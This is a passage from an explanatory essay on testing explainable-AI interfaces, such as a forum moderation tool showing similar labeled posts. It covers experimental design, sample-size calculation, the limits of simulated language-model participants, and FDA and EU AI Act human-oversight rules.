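Even if adding the hashtag changes the label to "allowed", the original post may still be a threat, since someone making a real threat could add the same hashtag.

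When a post uses a code that regular users invented last week, nothing in the training data resembles it, but the program will still return 50 neighbors, and all of them may be labeled "allowed". The interface therefore needs a distance check like the percentile described earlier for heartbeats. If the post is farther from its neighbors than 97% of the posts that the model labeled correctly, the screen shows "No similar posts on file" instead of a label. A moderator can still click to see the closest posts and check how poor the match is.

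By design, about 3% of ordinary, correctly labeled posts would also trigger this message, which seems tolerable. A worse problem is that a moderator may take a missing label to mean that nothing is wrong, as clinicians perhaps did when a system withheld its doubtful predictions. The post should therefore stay in the queue until someone decides what to do with it.

Finally, each neighbor has a button for reporting that its label looks wrong. The report goes to a second moderator, who can correct the archive. This would make the forum somewhat contestable in Cálem and colleagues' stricter sense.

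### How to test it

The test should answer whether moderators make better decisions about single posts, so working moderators should judge real posts under the forum's own rules.

1. Collect posts that the model didn't train on, including plenty that it labels wrongly. Ask a panel of senior moderators to label them with the full threads in view, and analyze posts on which the panel splits separately.
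2. Build three screens: the post alone, the post with the model's label, and the full interface.
3. Rotate the posts so that each appears on every screen, but never twice to the same moderator. Rotate the order of the screens too.
4. Record whether the moderator accepts the label, rejects it or refers the post, and how long the decision takes.
5. Calculate the agreement rate for correct labels and for wrong ones.

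The screen with only a label lets a researcher separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of getting any advice, but the heartbeat study left it out. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used the right comparisons, though on a small scale. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with the AI's dose alone, and with the dose and an explanation.

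The number of wrong labels matters more than the total number of posts. Suppose the designers hope to lower acceptance of wrong labels from 60% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.45 \times 0.55\big]}{(0.6 - 0.45)^2} \approx 170$$

decisions about wrong labels on each screen. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and the researchers draw posts at random, that takes 1,700 decisions per screen. If they make a third of the labels wrong, it takes 510. They will need more in practice, because one moderator's decisions tend to be alike, and so do different moderators' decisions about the same post. The heartbeat study had at most 56 decisions about wrong labels per screen.

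Adding errors may make moderators more suspicious than they would be at work. The two agreement rates can be used to calculate results for the real error rate, but only if moderators behave the same way at that rate as they do with the added errors. Researchers can check this with a follow-up study on ordinary posts.

Results should include how long people take with the tool, because they won't use a slow one. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 16 of 20 participants said that a tool had to be simple and work with their existing record systems, or they wouldn't use it. A made-up result for the forum shows how time can change the verdict on a tool. It assumes 1,000 posts, 100 of which have the wrong label.

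| | Label only | Full interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted | 60 | 45 |
| Correct labels rejected or referred | 90 | 108 |
| Time per post | 20 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Total time | 5.6 hours | 9.7 hours |

The full interface stops 15 more errors, but each of those takes about 17 minutes of extra work, and moderators don't accept 18 more correct labels. A forum might accept this tradeoff for threats but not for spam.

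### Why satisfaction and stand-in tasks mislead

Cálem and colleagues found no standard way of evaluating the interfaces in their survey. Some researchers recorded what experts said while using the tool, and others interviewed them afterward. Both methods reveal confusing screens, but people can like a tool that doesn't improve their decisions. With AICare, clinicians reported less mental workload and more confidence, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Zhu and colleagues present the added confidence as a benefit, but it is one only if the clinicians had been too unsure before. Otherwise, they became more confident while still making about as many mistakes.

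Interviews have a similar weakness when the scenarios contain no wrong predictions. The clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed weren't much troubled when two methods gave different explanations for one alert, as long as the alert was accurate, and every alert in the scenarios was. A clinician at a bedside doesn't yet know whether an alert is accurate, and conflicting explanations might be one of the few signs that it is wrong.

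Researchers also use proxy tasks in place of the real decision, such as asking people to guess what the model will predict or giving volunteers a simplified problem. Suresh and colleagues accept that these tasks are easier to set up, but consider them less reliable because participants aren't familiar with them and bring no expectations of their own. A moderator could learn to predict the model's labels perfectly, including the wrong ones, and still accept every label.

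### What simulated participants can replace

Recruiting moderators or physicians is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models in their place. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published experiments on explanations and ran them with 14 models as participants. They compared only the order in which models and people ranked the explanations, and didn't expect the models to reproduce people's scores. The average rank correlation was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

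That figure is less impressive than it looks for judging predictions. The experiment by Chen and colleagues had three conditions: no AI, advice with the important features marked, and advice with nearest neighbors. Of the six ways to rank three conditions, one matches the human order and scores 1, and two swap a single adjacent pair and score 0.5. A random order therefore scores 0.5 or better half the time. On the task that Kenny and colleagues treat as their main test of reliance, nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5 and four matched the human order. All 14 scores were positive, which is encouraging, though models with similar training may make similar choices.

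Kenny and colleagues also find that about 100 simulated trials are enough to recover most of a model's ranking. So the ranking is stable when the model repeats the exercise, but it can still differ from people's rankings.

The forum is especially unsuited to this method. In a second task from Chen and colleagues' experiment, which used short biographies, the language models were already so accurate without advice that explanations could help little. Kenny and colleagues warn about text classification in general for this reason. Their reliance test also measured final accuracy and had no condition with the prediction alone, so it can't replace the two agreement rates.

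Simulated participants could still save some work before designers test with people. If designers have six very different layouts but can test only two in moderated sessions, a simulation may help them choose which two. Kenny and colleagues recommend simulation as a complement to testing with people, mainly to reduce reliance on proxy metrics. These metrics, such as how few features a counterfactual changes, are calculated without any participants.

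### What the law requires

In the United States, software that gives clinicians recommendations falls outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets the conditions in Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. One condition is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation when they diagnose or treat a patient.

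Another condition of the exemption excludes software that analyzes medical images or signals from devices such as heart monitors. The heartbeat interface and a tool that reads X-rays would therefore remain medical devices, however well similar cases helped a physician review their reasons. The exemption is more relevant to software that works from a patient's written record.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. The forum's model probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but many diagnostic tools would.

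These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

Both laws concern what people can do with a system, and neither limits how many wrong predictions they may accept. If a screen shows three similar images that all support the AI's diagnosis, a physician can review them and override the diagnosis. In the dermatology experiment, lay people with such a screen still lost 17 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong. A provider who wants to show that oversight works would do better to measure both agreement rates than to list the screen's features.
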